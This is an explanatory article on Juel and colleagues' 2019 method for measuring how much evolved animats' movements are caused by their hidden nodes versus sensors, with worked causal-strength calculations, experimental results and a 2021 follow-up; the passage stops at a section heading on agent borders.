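# Bjørn Erik Juel and colleagues on when a simulated agent's actions are caused from within

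## What did Juel and colleagues set out to measure?

In research on artificial life, an agent is loosely defined as a system that senses its environment and acts on it. Its actions can have external causes, which reach it through its sensors, and internal ones, such as memories or built-in preferences. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure how much an agent's internal state and its sensors each contribute to causing a given action. They tried the method on small simulated agents with artificially evolved neural networks. Bjørn Erik Juel and Renzo Comolatti wrote the paper with Giulio Tononi and Larissa Albantakis of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and presented it at the Conference on Artificial Life in August 2019.

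If a wire runs straight from such an agent's sensor to its motor for leftward movement, a step to the left is a reflex. The agent goes left whenever something appears over the sensor, whatever happened before. If the agent instead goes left only when something has been over the sensor for two moments in a row, the current reading alone doesn't determine what it does. Its network also has to hold a trace of the earlier reading, and two agents with the same current reading may move differently because their traces differ.

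A few logic gates are enough to build both agents. Let S be the sensor, A an internal node and M the motor for leftward movement, each either on (1) or off (0). In the reflex agent, M copies the state S had one step earlier. In the agent with memory, A copies the state S had one step earlier, and M comes on only if S and A were both on one step earlier.

| S now | A now | M next, reflex agent | M next, agent with memory |
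|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last two rows the sensor reads the same, and node A alone determines whether the agent with memory moves. But the motor would also have stayed off without the sensor, so the step to the left is caused partly from inside the agent and partly from outside. That is why the question is better answered with a number than with a yes or no.

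Node A got its state from the sensor. Part of the movement's cause lies inside the agent one step back, but going back another step shows that all of it came in through the sensor, at two different moments. Juel and colleagues therefore looked at both the direct causes of an action and the causes of those causes, several steps into the past. When internal nodes feed back into themselves or each other, a trace of past input can last much longer than in this example, which makes the outside history harder to separate from the agent's own state.

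Juel came to the problem from consciousness research, having trained in physics and neuroscience and worked at the University of Oslo on markers of consciousness in EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp). According to Juel's *Funding & Rewards* page, Juel took up this project during a 2018 research visit to Tononi's laboratory, with Albantakis as main supervisor. Juel later co-authored the 2023 paper on version 4.0 of Tononi's integrated information theory, and the theory's teaching site, the *Integrated Information Theory Wiki* (2024), with Jeremiah Hendren, Matteo Grasso and Tononi.

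On the *Sitemap* page of the same personal website, Juel describes the paper as the start of a method for telling whether an action was the agent's own, rather than forced on it or the result of chance. This is a larger aim than the 2019 experiment could meet. The networks in it are deterministic, so chance plays no part in what they do, and the experiment cannot show how well the method would detect it. A sensor can also help cause an action without anything forcing that action. A driver who brakes at a red light is responding to something outside the car, but few people would say that the light forced the driver to brake. The measure compares the contribution of the nodes inside the network with that of the sensors. It takes a further argument to conclude from a large internal contribution that the action was the agent's own.

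### Animats and Markov Brains

The experiment uses animats, which are simulated agents that have sensors, motors and a small neural network and evolve to do a task. Each animat sits at the bottom of a grid and moves left or right to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Its network is a Markov Brain, a design that Hintze, Edlund and colleagues describe in *Markov Brains* (2017).

The network has up to two sensors, up to four hidden nodes and two motors, and each node is either on or off. A sensor is on when a block is directly above it, at any height, and off otherwise. The hidden nodes have no direct contact with the grid. The animat moves left if only the first motor is on (10), moves right if only the second is on (01), and stands still if both are on or both are off.

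At each time step, logic gates read the states of some nodes and write new states into others, all in parallel. A transition is the move from one state of the network to the next. The next state depends only on the present one, which is why the network is called "Markov". The network can still have memory because, as *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) points out, a node can repeatedly write its state back into itself or into another node.

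In these animats, only the hidden nodes can store anything in this way, and each animat has at most four of them, each either on or off. The environment overwrites the sensors at every step, and the simulation switches both motors off before each update so that they can't send signals back into the network. This makes the line between inside and outside unusually clear, because any information about the past that isn't in the current sensor input must be in the hidden nodes.

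The animats' wiring evolves rather than being designed. A genome, which is a long string of numbers, encodes the gates. In the scheme that Hintze and colleagues describe, the number 43 followed by 212 marks the start of a gene for a deterministic gate, and the numbers after it specify how many nodes the gate reads and writes, which nodes these are, and what the gate computes. Mutations alter the genome between generations, and animats that deal correctly with more blocks tend to leave more offspring. Selection depends on performance, regardless of how tidy the wiring is. Hintze and colleagues report that evolved Markov Brains spread a piece of information over many nodes instead of keeping it in one, so an investigator cannot simply find the node that holds the memory and check whether it was on.

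The investigator can describe everything the network is capable of in a single table, which lists each state it may be in now, each state that may follow, and the probability of going from one to the other. In the 2019 animats, every probability is 0 or 1. Their eight on/off nodes have 2⁸ = 256 joint states. But the motors are always off before an update, so only the sensors and hidden nodes can affect what comes next, and these have 2⁶ = 64 joint states. For any movement an animat makes, a computer can check all 64 states that might have preceded it and find which ones lead to that movement.

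Juel and colleagues chose Markov Brains largely because the networks are small enough for a complete causal analysis, yet evolve fairly complex behavior. With sparse connections that may loop back, they also resemble biological nervous systems more closely than conventional machine-learning networks do. The analysis is hard to scale because every extra node doubles the number of states. A network with two sensors and thirty hidden nodes would have more than four billion states to check, and the analysis must also consider the many groups of nodes that might jointly be a cause. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's Center for Sleep and Consciousness acknowledges in its web page *Actual Causation* that the full analysis has so far worked only for rather small networks.

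### Why a full record does not explain an action

Juel and colleagues thought such analysis was needed even in a simulation, where the experimenter can log the state of every node at every step. They gave the example of AlphaGo, the deep neural network that had beaten human champions at the board game Go. As of 2019, they thought an engineer could in principle record all of AlphaGo's parameters and still have no principled set of tools for working out why it played a particular move. They connected this with the problem of holding AI systems to account.

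Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues made the argument more fully in *What Caused What?* (2019), the paper that supplies the causal method. They wrote that a detailed record of what happened before an event rarely gives a satisfactory explanation of why the event occurred. They also distinguished general causation from actual causation. General causation concerns types of event, such as whether a certain kind of position tends to lead AlphaGo to a certain kind of move. Actual causation concerns a single event, such as which part of the pattern on the board brought about a particular move. An agent's action is a single event, so Juel's question is about actual causation.

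The two agents with nodes S, A and M show why a record of activity may not reveal what causes an agent to move. If a block stays over the sensor for a long time, the log of the agent with memory shows S, A and M all on at every step after the first couple. The reflex agent would produce the same log if it had a spare node A that copied the sensor and connected to nothing else, even though A helps cause the movement only in the agent with memory. To tell the two agents apart, one has to switch A off while S stays on and see whether the agent still moves.

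Albantakis and colleagues expressed this difference in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where p(B | A) is the probability of B after someone observes A, and p(B | do(A)) is the probability of B after someone sets A from outside. These probabilities can differ. In the example, p(M = 1 | do(S = 1, A = 0)) is 1 for the reflex agent and 0 for the agent with memory. An animat's transition table gives the result of every such intervention, including those that put the network into a state it never enters while doing its task.

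### What the method takes from integrated information theory

Juel and colleagues got the idea of finding causes by intervening on every state at once through integrated information theory (IIT). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, Tononi first proposed IIT in 2004 to explain what consciousness is and where it comes from. The theory identifies consciousness with a system's irreducible causal power over itself. To assess that power, one works out how the system would behave from each possible state, and then how much of this causal structure would be lost if the connections between its parts were cut. Integrated information, or Φ (phi), is the loss from the least damaging cut. In a purely feed-forward network, signals never return to a part they have left, so a cut in the return direction removes nothing and Φ is zero.

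Φ measures how integrated a network is in a given state, without reference to any particular movement, so it doesn't measure whether an action came from within. In the simplest block-catching task in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014), 13 of 50 evolutionary runs ended with an animat that made no mistakes, and in 7 of those 13 the network had a Φ of zero. Those seven networks still had memory, from two hidden nodes, each feeding back into itself. IIT does not count such self-loops as integration, but a hidden node with a self-loop can still help cause a step to the left.

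The 2019 method takes five requirements for causes from IIT. Albantakis and colleagues list them in *What Caused What?* as realization, composition, information, integration and exclusion. IIT applies them to potential causes, meaning the past states that a system's present state leaves open. *What Caused What?* adapts them to the causes at work in a transition that actually happened. A reader could accept the requirements as a sensible account of causation and remain unpersuaded that Φ has anything to do with consciousness. But the requirements are themselves open to dispute, and Juel and colleagues grant that no single account of actual causation is widely accepted. Their figures for how far an action came from within depend on these requirements being a good account of causation.

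### The hypothesis

Juel and colleagues expected internal causes to contribute more to an animat's actions if it had evolved for a task that was hard relative to its sensors. They made tasks harder in this sense both by complicating the block sorting and by giving animats fewer sensors for the same sorting. They also expected the chain of earlier causes behind an action to reflect how much memory the task required.

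The expectation grew out of the 2014 study, whose simplest task was to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. An animat with two sensors can tell these apart from a single reading, because a one-unit gap separates the sensors and only the wider block can turn both on at once. It needs memory only to work out which way the block is drifting. With one sensor disabled, the animat also needs a sequence of readings to work out the block's size. Albantakis and colleagues found that animats with a single hidden node got up to 92.2% of trials right with two sensors, but no more than 67.2% with one. The one-sensor animats also evolved networks with higher Φ.

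These findings describe how the networks are organized, averaged over the states that an animat passes through. They do not establish what causes any one movement, since even a densely connected network may at a given moment be reacting to its sensors alone. The 2019 measure was meant to identify the causes of individual movements.

Part of the hypothesis is almost certain in advance. If a task cannot be done without memory, and only hidden nodes can store anything, then the animats that succeed must be using their hidden nodes. It is much harder to predict how large a share of the causation those nodes will have. A more difficult task may require an animat to rely more on both its sensors and its memory, and if both contributions grow in proportion, the internal share will not rise.

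## How does the method find the causes of an action?

In the framework of *What Caused What?*, an investigator starts from the state that a motor actually took and looks back one step. Only some of the possible states of the sensors and hidden nodes would have produced that motor state. The investigator discards the rest and checks which nodes' actual states this makes more probable.

In the agent with memory, the motor M comes on only if the sensor S and the hidden node A were both on one step earlier. The analysis starts by giving each of the four joint states of S and A a probability of 1/4. If M is on, S and A must both have been on, so the probability of that state rises from 1/4 to 1. If M is off, the other three states remain possible, each with a probability of 1/3.

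For a single motor node, the causal strength of a candidate cause is the logarithm of this change in probability:

α = log₂ [ p(candidate cause | motor state) / p(candidate cause) ]

A strength of 1 bit means the motor state doubles the candidate's probability, and a negative strength means the motor state lowers that probability. The candidates are single nodes and groups of nodes in the states they actually had, and the candidate with the highest strength is the actual cause.

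| What happened | Candidate cause | Probability before | Probability given M | α (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S on, A on, so M on | S on | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| | A on | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| | S on and A on | 1/4 | 1 | 2 |
| S off, A on, so M off | S off | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.415 |
| | A on | 1/2 | 1/3 | −0.585 |
| | S off and A on | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.415 |

When sensor S and node A are both on, the pair is the strongest candidate, at 2 bits, so it is the actual cause. Juel and colleagues divide a cause's strength equally among its nodes, which gives A 1 bit and makes the hidden ratio 50%. The agent is therefore partly self-driven in this state. When S is off and A is on, S alone ties with the pair at 0.415 bits. The smaller set is then the actual cause, because A adds nothing, so the hidden ratio is zero and the agent is wholly driven by its sensor.

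If S is on and A is off, A alone keeps the motor off, and the hidden ratio is 100%. If both are off, either alone would have kept the motor off, so S and A tie at 0.415 bits. Albantakis and colleagues leave undetermined which one is the cause. The hidden ratio could then be 0% or 100%, and Juel and colleagues do not say how they treated such ties.

This step applies four of the framework's five requirements. Realization restricts the candidates to what actually happened, and composition allows groups of nodes as well as single ones. Information requires the motor state to raise the probability of its cause, and exclusion allows it only one cause. Composition matters because a group of nodes can be a cause even when none of its members is a cause alone. If M came on whenever S and A were in the same state, finding M on would leave the separate probabilities for S and A unchanged but double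 the probability that both were on.

The starting probabilities are equal by design, because Albantakis and colleagues argue that how often a state occurs is irrelevant to what caused what on a particular occasion. But if A were on 99% of the time, many people would say that the sensor made the motor come on, much as they blame a fire on the spark and not on the oxygen in the room. The framework can accommodate this view if the investigator treats A as a fixed background condition. M then copies S, the cause is the sensor alone with 1 bit, and the hidden ratio falls from 50% to zero. Juel and colleagues treated all sensors and hidden nodes as variables, and their figures depend on that decision.

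Strength also depends on how rarely a mechanism produces a given output. M stays off after three states in four, so no cause of its staying off can be stronger than 0.415 bits. Differences in total strength between animats therefore partly reflect which logic gates they evolved.

The framework also covers networks with an element of chance. In one example, a node copies its input correctly 90% of the time. If the input is on and the node comes on, the causal strength is 0.848 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect copy. If the node goes off instead, its state has no cause in the network. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that the cause is then either physical noise or something missing from the model. In principle, this would separate chance movements from those caused within the network, but the 2019 animats were deterministic and made no chance movements.

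### Why two motors can have three causes

An animat's movement is the joint state of its two motors, which can have a cause beyond the causes of each motor's state. Suppose the first motor comes on if S or A is on, and the second only if both are. When S is on and A is off, the first motor is on and the second is off, so the animat steps left. Considered separately, the first motor is on because S was on, and the second is off because A was off, each with a causal strength of 0.415 bits.

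Taken together, the two motor states leave only two possible earlier states: S on with A off, or A on with S off. The one that actually occurred therefore has a probability of 1/2. The fifth requirement, integration, is that the joint state must pin down its cause better than its parts do separately. The investigator tests this with a partition, which lets each motor bear on only some of the earlier nodes. If the first motor bears only on S, its being on makes it 2/3 likely that S was on. If the second bears only on A, its being off makes it 2/3 likely that A was off. Multiplying these gives 4/9, slightly less than 1/2. Every other partition gives a lower figure, and the framework uses the one that loses least:

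α = log₂ [ p(cause | joint motor state) / p(cause | partitioned motor state) ] = log₂ [ (1/2) / (4/9) ] ≈ 0.17 bits

Albantakis and colleagues obtain the same figure for this pair of gates. The extra cause arises because both motors take input from the same two nodes. If each motor had its own pair of inputs, the joint state would have no cause of its own. The three strengths here add up to exactly 1 bit, which is consistent with the joint motor state halving the number of possible earlier states.

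### A step to the right

Juel and colleagues work through one movement of an evolved animat. Its network has sensors S1 and S2, hidden nodes A to D, and motors M1 and M2. At step 15 of a trial, M1 is off and M2 is on, so the animat moves right.

| Motor state at step 15 | Cause at step 14 | α (bits) | Hidden nodes in the cause | Their share (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 off | S2 on, D on | 1.415 | 1 of 2 | 0.708 |
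| M2 on | S2 on, B off, C off | 0.415 | 2 of 3 | 0.277 |
| M1 off and M2 on | S2 on, B off, C off | 0.415 | 2 of 3 | 0.277 |

The probability that S2 and D were both on rises from 1/4 to 2/3 given that M1 is off, while the probability of M2's cause rises only from 1/8 to 1/6 given that M2 is on.

The hidden nodes' shares add up to about 1.26 of 2.245 bits, or 56%. This total and the last column are calculated from the strengths that Juel and colleagues report. They define the hidden ratio of direct causes "per purview". If that means averaging the separate ratios of the three causes, the hidden ratio is 61%.

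B and C help cause the movement by being off. S1 connects directly to both motors, but its being off does not contribute to this movement. At step 32 the animat moves right again, and this time S1's being off does contribute, so the same movement has different causes on the two occasions even though the wiring is the same.

The weakest step in this calculation is dividing the strength by the number of nodes. Juel and colleagues did not compute separate strengths for the sensors and hidden nodes within a cause, because these subsets are not themselves actual causes. But the members of a cause can matter unequally. *What Caused What?* gives the example of a node F with five inputs, A to E. When A and B match, F copies them. When they differ but the other three inputs all match B, F copies A. Otherwise, F takes the majority value of its inputs. When only A and B are on, F comes on, and that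 pair is one of two tied causes. With its inputs set at random, F comes on half the time. Fixing A on raises this to 13/16, while fixing B on raises it only to 11/16. If A were a sensor and B a hidden node, counting nodes would give each half the credit. A later version of the measure divides the credit with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff.

### Tracing the causes further back

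The hidden nodes that help cause a movement have causes of their own. To find them, Juel and colleagues pool the nodes from all the direct causes into a "joint purview". For the movement at step 15, this consists of S2, B, C and D at step 14. They give the states of these nodes as (0,1,0,1), but this must be a mistake, since the causes they list imply (1,0,0,1). Albantakis's 2019 slides, *A quantitative account of agents and their actions*, also show S2 and D on and B off before what appears to be the same movement.

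They then treat the joint purview as they treated the motors and look for its causes at step 13. They pool the nodes in those causes, look for the pooled nodes' causes at step 12, and so on. The environment sets each sensor's state, so that state has no cause inside the network. The backtracking stops when every cause consists only of sensors, or after 15 steps. They analyze only movements after step 15, so every movement has the same length of history.

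In the agent with memory, the chain has two links. M came on because S and A were on, a link of 2 bits. A was on because S had been on one step earlier, a link of 1 bit, and the chain ends there. A accounts for 1 of the chain's 3 bits, so the hidden ratio falls from a half to a third.

Feedback makes causal chains longer. Suppose that a hidden node, A, turns on when the sensor does and then keeps itself on, and that the motor copies A. If a block last passed over the sensor and switched A on ten steps ago, the method traces the chain back through A to the sensor. If this happened 20 steps ago, the search reaches its limit before it gets to the sensor, and the method attributes the movement entirely to A. The limit makes movements comparable, but it also means that the method treats a sufficiently old trace of the outside world as purely internal.

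A harder problem is that a cause of a cause may not itself be a cause. Juel and colleagues describe this question, known as causal transitivity, as highly debated and did not try to settle it. Suppose that in a small network, hidden node B copies the sensor, hidden node C takes the opposite state, and the motor comes on if either node is on. One of them is always on, so the motor comes on whatever the sensor reads. But if the sensor was on, backtracking finds that B caused the motor to come on and that the sensor caused B to come on. Backtracking therefore includes the sensor in the causal history of a movement that the sensor could not have changed.

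One could instead compute directly how the motor depends on the network two steps earlier, which would give the sensor a strength of zero. But Albantakis and colleagues point out that this ignores the states the network actually passed through in between, and they leave the role of those states to future work. For now, it is safer to read a backtracking result as showing how influence could have passed through the network than as showing what made the difference to the movement.

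### Rival accounts of causation

Even for a single step, other accounts of causation would identify causes differently. One of the most influential, by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, builds on the "but-for" test, by which S caused M to come on if M would have stayed off without S. This test fails when something else would have had the same effect, so Halpern and Pearl also let the investigator change other nodes, under conditions that differ between three versions of their definition. Each version classifies every candidate as a cause or not, without measuring its strength.

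Albantakis and colleagues compare these definitions with their own using a forest fire that needs both lightning and a dropped match. The fire has the same logic as the agent with memory when both its nodes are on. Under all three versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition, there are two separate causes, whereas under the framework the pair is a single cause. When S is off and A is on, the sensor alone kept the motor off under every account. When both are off, S and A are separate causes under the original and updated versions, and the pair is the cause under the modified version. Under the framework, the cause is one or the other, but which one is undetermined. A hidden node that plays some part under Halpern and Pearl's definitions may therefore not be counted in the hidden ratio.

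The framework also includes a forward analysis, from earlier nodes to their effects, which does identify both nodes. In this state, S and A each count as having the effect of keeping M off. But Juel and colleagues used only the backward analysis.

Albantakis and colleagues defend the rule of one cause per occurrence with an election in which all 11 voters choose the same candidate and six votes are enough to win. Halpern's modified definition counts every group of six voters as a cause, so each voter contributes to 252 causes, which they consider needless. Their complaint is reasonable for elections, but the rule is awkward for measuring how far an action comes from within, precisely when the sensors and the hidden nodes would each have been enough to produce the action.

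The philosopher Brad Weslake allows only single variables as causes, which rules out joint causes. Weslake also observed that definitions in this tradition gain new conditions to handle new counterexamples, without deeper justification. Albantakis and colleagues agree, and offer their five requirements as a principled alternative. But they made the comparison themselves, and they judge each answer largely by whether it fits the logic of the mechanism. Halpern and Pearl put more weight on whether a definition matches people's intuitions about particular cases, and an account can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

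### The cost of the search

Considering every group of nodes takes a lot of computation in large networks. An animat's two sensors and four hidden nodes form only 2⁶ − 1 = 63 groups, and a movement has up to three motor states to explain, so there are at most 189 pairs of cause and effect to check. But a hundred nodes form about 10³⁰ groups. Sparse wiring leaves fewer groups to check, because only nodes connected directly to a motor can be among its direct causes. This doesn't help in networks where each unit receives input from hundreds of others.

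Backtracking adds to the work. The three hidden nodes in the joint purview at step 14 form seven groups, each of which may have its own cause among the 63 candidates. One further step back therefore involves up to 441 pairs of a group and a candidate cause, and for groups of two or three nodes the investigator must also test the possible partitions. The Center for Sleep and Consciousness aims to use artificial neural networks to develop and test approximations that would make larger systems manageable.

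## What did the experiments on evolved agents show?

Juel and colleagues evolved animats in three conditions and compared the causes of their movements. In each trial, one block falls from the top left corner of a grid 35 units high and 16 wide, drifting left or right. A block that leaves the grid on one side reappears on the other. The animat is three units wide and starts from each position along the bottom in turn. It catches the block if the two overlap when the block lands, and otherwise avoids it. Its fitness is the percentage of blocks it correctly catches or avoids.

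| Condition | Sensors | Block widths to catch | Block widths to avoid | Populations reaching 80% fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 | 49 of 50 |
| One-sensor | 1 (the left) | 1 | 3 | 11 of 50 |
| Hard-task | 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 48 of 50 |

An animat with one sensor has to judge a block's width by how long the sensor stays on. If the animat stands still, a one-unit block turns the sensor on for one step and a three-unit block for three. In the hard task, only blocks three or four units wide can turn on both sensors at once, which distinguishes this pair of sizes from the two narrower ones. But each pair contains one size to catch and one to avoid, so the animat also needs at least one earlier reading, as Albantakis and colleagues explained when they introduced the task in 2014.

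Each condition had 50 separate populations of 100 animats, which started with random genomes and evolved for 30,000 generations.

Reaching 80% is weaker evidence of success in the hard task than in the other two conditions. An animat that catches one-unit blocks and avoids everything wider gets three of the four sizes right, for a score of 75%. Some of the 48 successful populations may therefore have done only a little better than this simpler strategy.

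Few populations in the one-sensor condition reached 80%, and Juel and colleagues based their main one-sensor results on the 11 that did. This was reasonable because they wanted to describe animats that had evolved successfully, but it compares the best fifth of one condition with all the populations in the other two. An animat with fewer sensors has to rely more on memory, so selecting the successful ones probably also favors those that use their hidden nodes most.

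Juel and colleagues used bootstrap resampling to judge whether two conditions differed. They repeatedly drew random samples from the animats in a condition, with repeats allowed, and calculated each sample's mean. The middle 95% of these means formed an interval, and they took non-overlapping intervals as a sign of a significant difference. For two groups of similar size and spread, this is stricter than the usual 5% test, with a p-value threshold of about 0.006. They plotted 18 measures for three pairs of conditions and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. But 54 comparisons at that threshold would produce fewer than one false positive on average, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The small number of one-sensor animats is a bigger concern, because bootstrap intervals from 11 cases tend to be too narrow.

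### The causes of the movements

In the one-sensor animats, hidden nodes contributed more causal strength to the direct causes of movements than in either of the other conditions, and sensors contributed less. The hidden ratio was therefore significantly higher, as hypothesized.

The hard-task animats did not fit the prediction. Their cause purviews contained more nodes than those of the baseline animats, but their hidden nodes contributed less causal strength, and the total strength was also lower. Their hidden ratio was about the same. A cause with more nodes can be weaker, as in the step to the right described earlier, where the causes with three nodes were weaker than the cause with two.

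| Compared with the baseline | One-sensor (fittest animats) | Hard-task |
|---|---|---|
| *Direct causes* | | |
| Hidden strength | higher | lower |
| Hidden ratio | higher | similar |
| Nodes in the cause purviews | fewer | more |
| *Backtracking* | | |
| Total, sensor and hidden strength | higher | higher |
| Hidden ratio | higher | not higher |
| Duration and complexity of the chain | higher | higher |

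Backtracking produces a grid for each movement, with a row for each step into the past and a column for each node. Each cell shows how much causal strength the node contributes at that step. Juel and colleagues added up the cells to get the total strength. They measured the causal chain's duration by the area it fills in the grid, adjusted for the number of nodes. They measured its complexity by the number of different rows. If a single hidden node keeps itself on for ten steps, the chain is long but its rows are nearly all alike, so its complexity is low.

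Both harder conditions had longer, more complex and stronger chains than the baseline. The chains were stronger partly because they were longer, which gave them more cells to add up. But the hidden ratio rose only in the one-sensor condition. In the hard task, the sensors and the hidden nodes both contributed more, so the balance between them stayed about the same.

The results therefore support the hypothesis only in part. Tasks that needed more memory produced animats whose movements had longer causal histories. But the hidden ratio, the internal share of the causation, rose only when the animats had lost a sensor, not when the task alone was made harder. In a later summary on the *Sitemap* page, Juel writes that internal causation "systematically depended on task difficulty and sensor constraints". The experiment supports the part about sensors better than the part about difficulty.

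Even the one-sensor result may partly reflect the smaller number of sensors. Hidden nodes make up 67% of the nodes that could be causes when an animat has two sensors and four hidden nodes, and 80% when it has only one sensor. If causes were chosen at random from these nodes, the hidden ratio would rise by 13 percentage points without any change in how the animats used their memory. Juel and colleagues adjusted the duration of the chains for the missing sensor, but not the hidden ratio. Comparing each condition's ratio with the value expected from its number of nodes would help show how much of the rise came from greater reliance on memory.

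Juel and colleagues explain the mixed results by a difference between the two harder conditions. Both require more memory than the baseline, which lengthens the causal chains. But the hard task also has more kinds of block, while the animat has the same few movements to choose from. The right movement therefore depends more on context, and its direct causes are spread over more nodes, including both sensors and hidden nodes. On this view, backtracking mainly reflects the need for memory, and the direct causes reflect how much an action depends on context.

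This explanation is plausible, but Juel and colleagues offered it after seeing the results, and their experiment did not include a hard task with one sensor, the condition that would best test it. If they are right, animats evolved in that condition should have larger cause purviews than animats evolved with one sensor on the easy task, and a higher hidden ratio than animats evolved with two sensors on the hard task.

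### Could the wiring explain the results?

Juel and colleagues also consider whether the differences simply reflect how the networks are wired. Animats from the harder conditions had more hidden nodes connected to the rest of the network. Connections between hidden nodes were least dense in the baseline, denser in the hard task and densest with one sensor, which matches the order of difficulty judged by average fitness. These extra nodes and connections could by themselves produce longer chains and more hidden strength. If so, counting connections would give much the same answer as the causal analysis, with far less computation.

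Juel and colleagues first reply that the connections to the motors hardly differed between conditions, while the causal strengths of sensors and hidden nodes did. In the 2019 slides, Albantakis also reports no difference in motor connectivity. Only nodes connected to a motor can directly cause its state, so if these connections are similar, the difference in causal strength must come from what the logic gates do with their inputs. The best evidence for this comes from the hard task, where the animats had as many sensors as the baseline animats and a similar density of connections to the motors, but larger cause purviews and lower hidden strength.

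The argument is weaker for the one-sensor condition. Density is the number of connections divided by the number possible, and one sensor has half as many possible connections to the motors as two sensors. If the calculation accounted for this, an equal density would mean half as many connections from sensors to motors, so a simple count of connections would also predict the lower sensor strength. The argument also does not apply to the backtracking results, because any hidden node with a path to a motor can contribute to a causal chain, and the connections between hidden nodes did differ.

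Their second reply is that the causes of an action can change while the wiring stays the same, as in the two steps to the right described earlier. A description of the whole network cannot capture this difference.

This is a good reason to use the method for explaining individual movements. But the comparisons between conditions average over many transitions, and Juel and colleagues acknowledge that correlations with wiring may appear in such averages. They suggest that future work could examine how the causes vary with the block's size and direction, and with whether the animat should catch or avoid it. Such a study would make more use of the causal analysis's advantages over counting connections.

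### A second task and a revised measure

Although Juel and colleagues made their code public, no independent replication of the 2019 experiment seems to have appeared. Olesen, Waade, Albantakis and colleagues extended the earlier work on animat evolution in *Phi fluctuates with surprisal* (2023). They found that as animats became fitter and their networks more integrated, their sensor inputs became less surprising, meaning statistically less improbable. They studied Φ and did not test whether harder tasks raise the hidden ratio.

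Albantakis, one of the original developers of the measure of internal causation, compared it with other proposed measures of autonomy in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (2021). The agents in this study performed a task equally well but had different networks. They were again controlled by Markov Brains with up to four hidden nodes, but they now had three motors and had to follow a path. They earned a point for each location they visited along the path and lost a quarter of a point for each step off it. Symbols on the path showed where to turn left or right.

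The agents evolved under three conditions, with 50 evolutionary runs in each. In the first, the two turn symbols always had the same meaning, so an agent could evolve a fixed response to each. In the second, their meanings changed at random between trials, so an agent had to learn what each symbol meant and remember it. The third also had random meanings but drew on four symbols. Albantakis ran the first condition for 50,000 generations and the other two for 150,000, then took one agent from the end of each run. All 50 agents from the first condition completed every path, as did 31 from the second and 16 from the third. These 97 agents also completed two new paths, so they had not merely adapted to the paths they evolved on.

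Some agents completed the paths without remembering what the symbols meant. Two of the 16 successful agents in the four-symbol condition had no working connection to either of the sensors that read the symbols. They must have found another way to follow the path, which may have taken extra steps.

For this study, Albantakis used the Shapley value to divide the credit within a cause, instead of dividing it equally. A node's Shapley value is the causal strength it adds when the nodes join the cause one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

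The node F described earlier, whose inputs A and B matter unequally, is an example of this effect. When only A and B are on, A has a strength of 0.70 bits by itself, B has 0.46, and the two together have 1 bit. A therefore contributes 0.70 bits if it joins first and 0.54 if it joins after B, an average of 0.62. B contributes 0.46 bits if it joins first and 0.30 if it joins after A, an average of 0.38. If A is a sensor and B is a hidden node, the hidden share is 38%, whereas counting nodes would make it 50%.

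The averaging method also changed in 2021 to give common transitions more weight, so an agent's score better reflected what usually caused its actions. In 2019, each distinct transition had counted once, however often it occurred.

The hidden share varied widely within each condition, with no clear difference between conditions. Albantakis thinks this variation suggests that the agents had evolved many different ways of doing the same task. The result is also relevant to the 2019 hypothesis. Agents had the same four sensors in the first two conditions, but the second required more memory, and its successful agents had more connected hidden nodes (3.4 on average, compared with 1.9). Even so, their actions were not clearly more internally caused. One possible reason is that they also used more of their sensors. In the second condition, 21 of the 31 successful agents used all four, compared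 with 10 of the 50 in the first. As in the hard block-catching task, agents that needed more memory may also have needed more sensor input.

The hidden share did not correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy. One of these is how uncertain the states of the hidden nodes and motors remain when the last four sensor readings are known. It was close to zero when the symbols had fixed meanings and about 1 bit when they were random, and it varied little between agents in the same condition. Albantakis thinks that in the two-symbol condition this bit is probably the agent's memory of which symbol means left and which means right. This measure therefore reflects what the task requires, while the hidden share depends more on how a particular network performs it.

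Albantakis concludes that the hidden share captures an aspect of autonomy that the other measures miss. But the lack of correlation could also mean that the hidden share is sensitive to details that have little to do with autonomy. Suppose a hidden node only copies a sensor and passes the signal to a motor one step later. The hidden node is then the only direct cause of the motor's state, so the hidden share is 100%, even though the agent is only carrying out a delayed reflex. Backtracking would trace the signal to the sensor, but the 2021 measure includes only direct causes.

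One agent that Albantakis describes may be partly of this kind. It evolved with fixed symbols and had a high hidden share, but its Φ was zero because there were no feedback loops between its hidden nodes. It also scored low on a causal version of the uncertainty measure, which tests the network with every possible sequence of sensor inputs, so its last four sensor readings largely determined what its hidden nodes and motors did. The hidden nodes directly caused much of its behavior, but they seem to have held little information beyond recent sensor input.

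Another agent from the same condition had an intermediate Φ but a low hidden share. Some of its hidden nodes formed a feedback loop, but its movements were mostly direct responses to its sensors. Albantakis chose these agents as illustrations and does not say how common they were among the 97. Still, they show that hidden nodes can cause most of an agent's actions without forming an integrated network, and that a network can be integrated even when its hidden nodes contribute little to the agent's actions.

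## Does being caused from within make an action the agent's own, in animats or in AI systems?

In the 2019 experiment, "agent" simply meant a set of nodes that the experimenters had marked off in advance. Juel and colleagues thought this was good enough for measuring causes but not for explaining agency. At the end of their paper they put forward a stricter definition, which they credit to Albantakis's essay *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017). On this definition, an agent is an open physical system that meets two conditions:

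1. It has stable causal borders that it defines and maintains itself.
2. It can perform actions that originate causally within it.

Albantakis's 2019 slides word the second condition more loosely, so that an action need only be partially caused from within.

The hidden ratio is relevant only to the second condition. The experimenters decided which nodes belonged to an animat, and the simulation kept that set fixed. An animat's wiring also does not change during its life, so nothing it does can strengthen or damage its own border.

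### Where an agent ends

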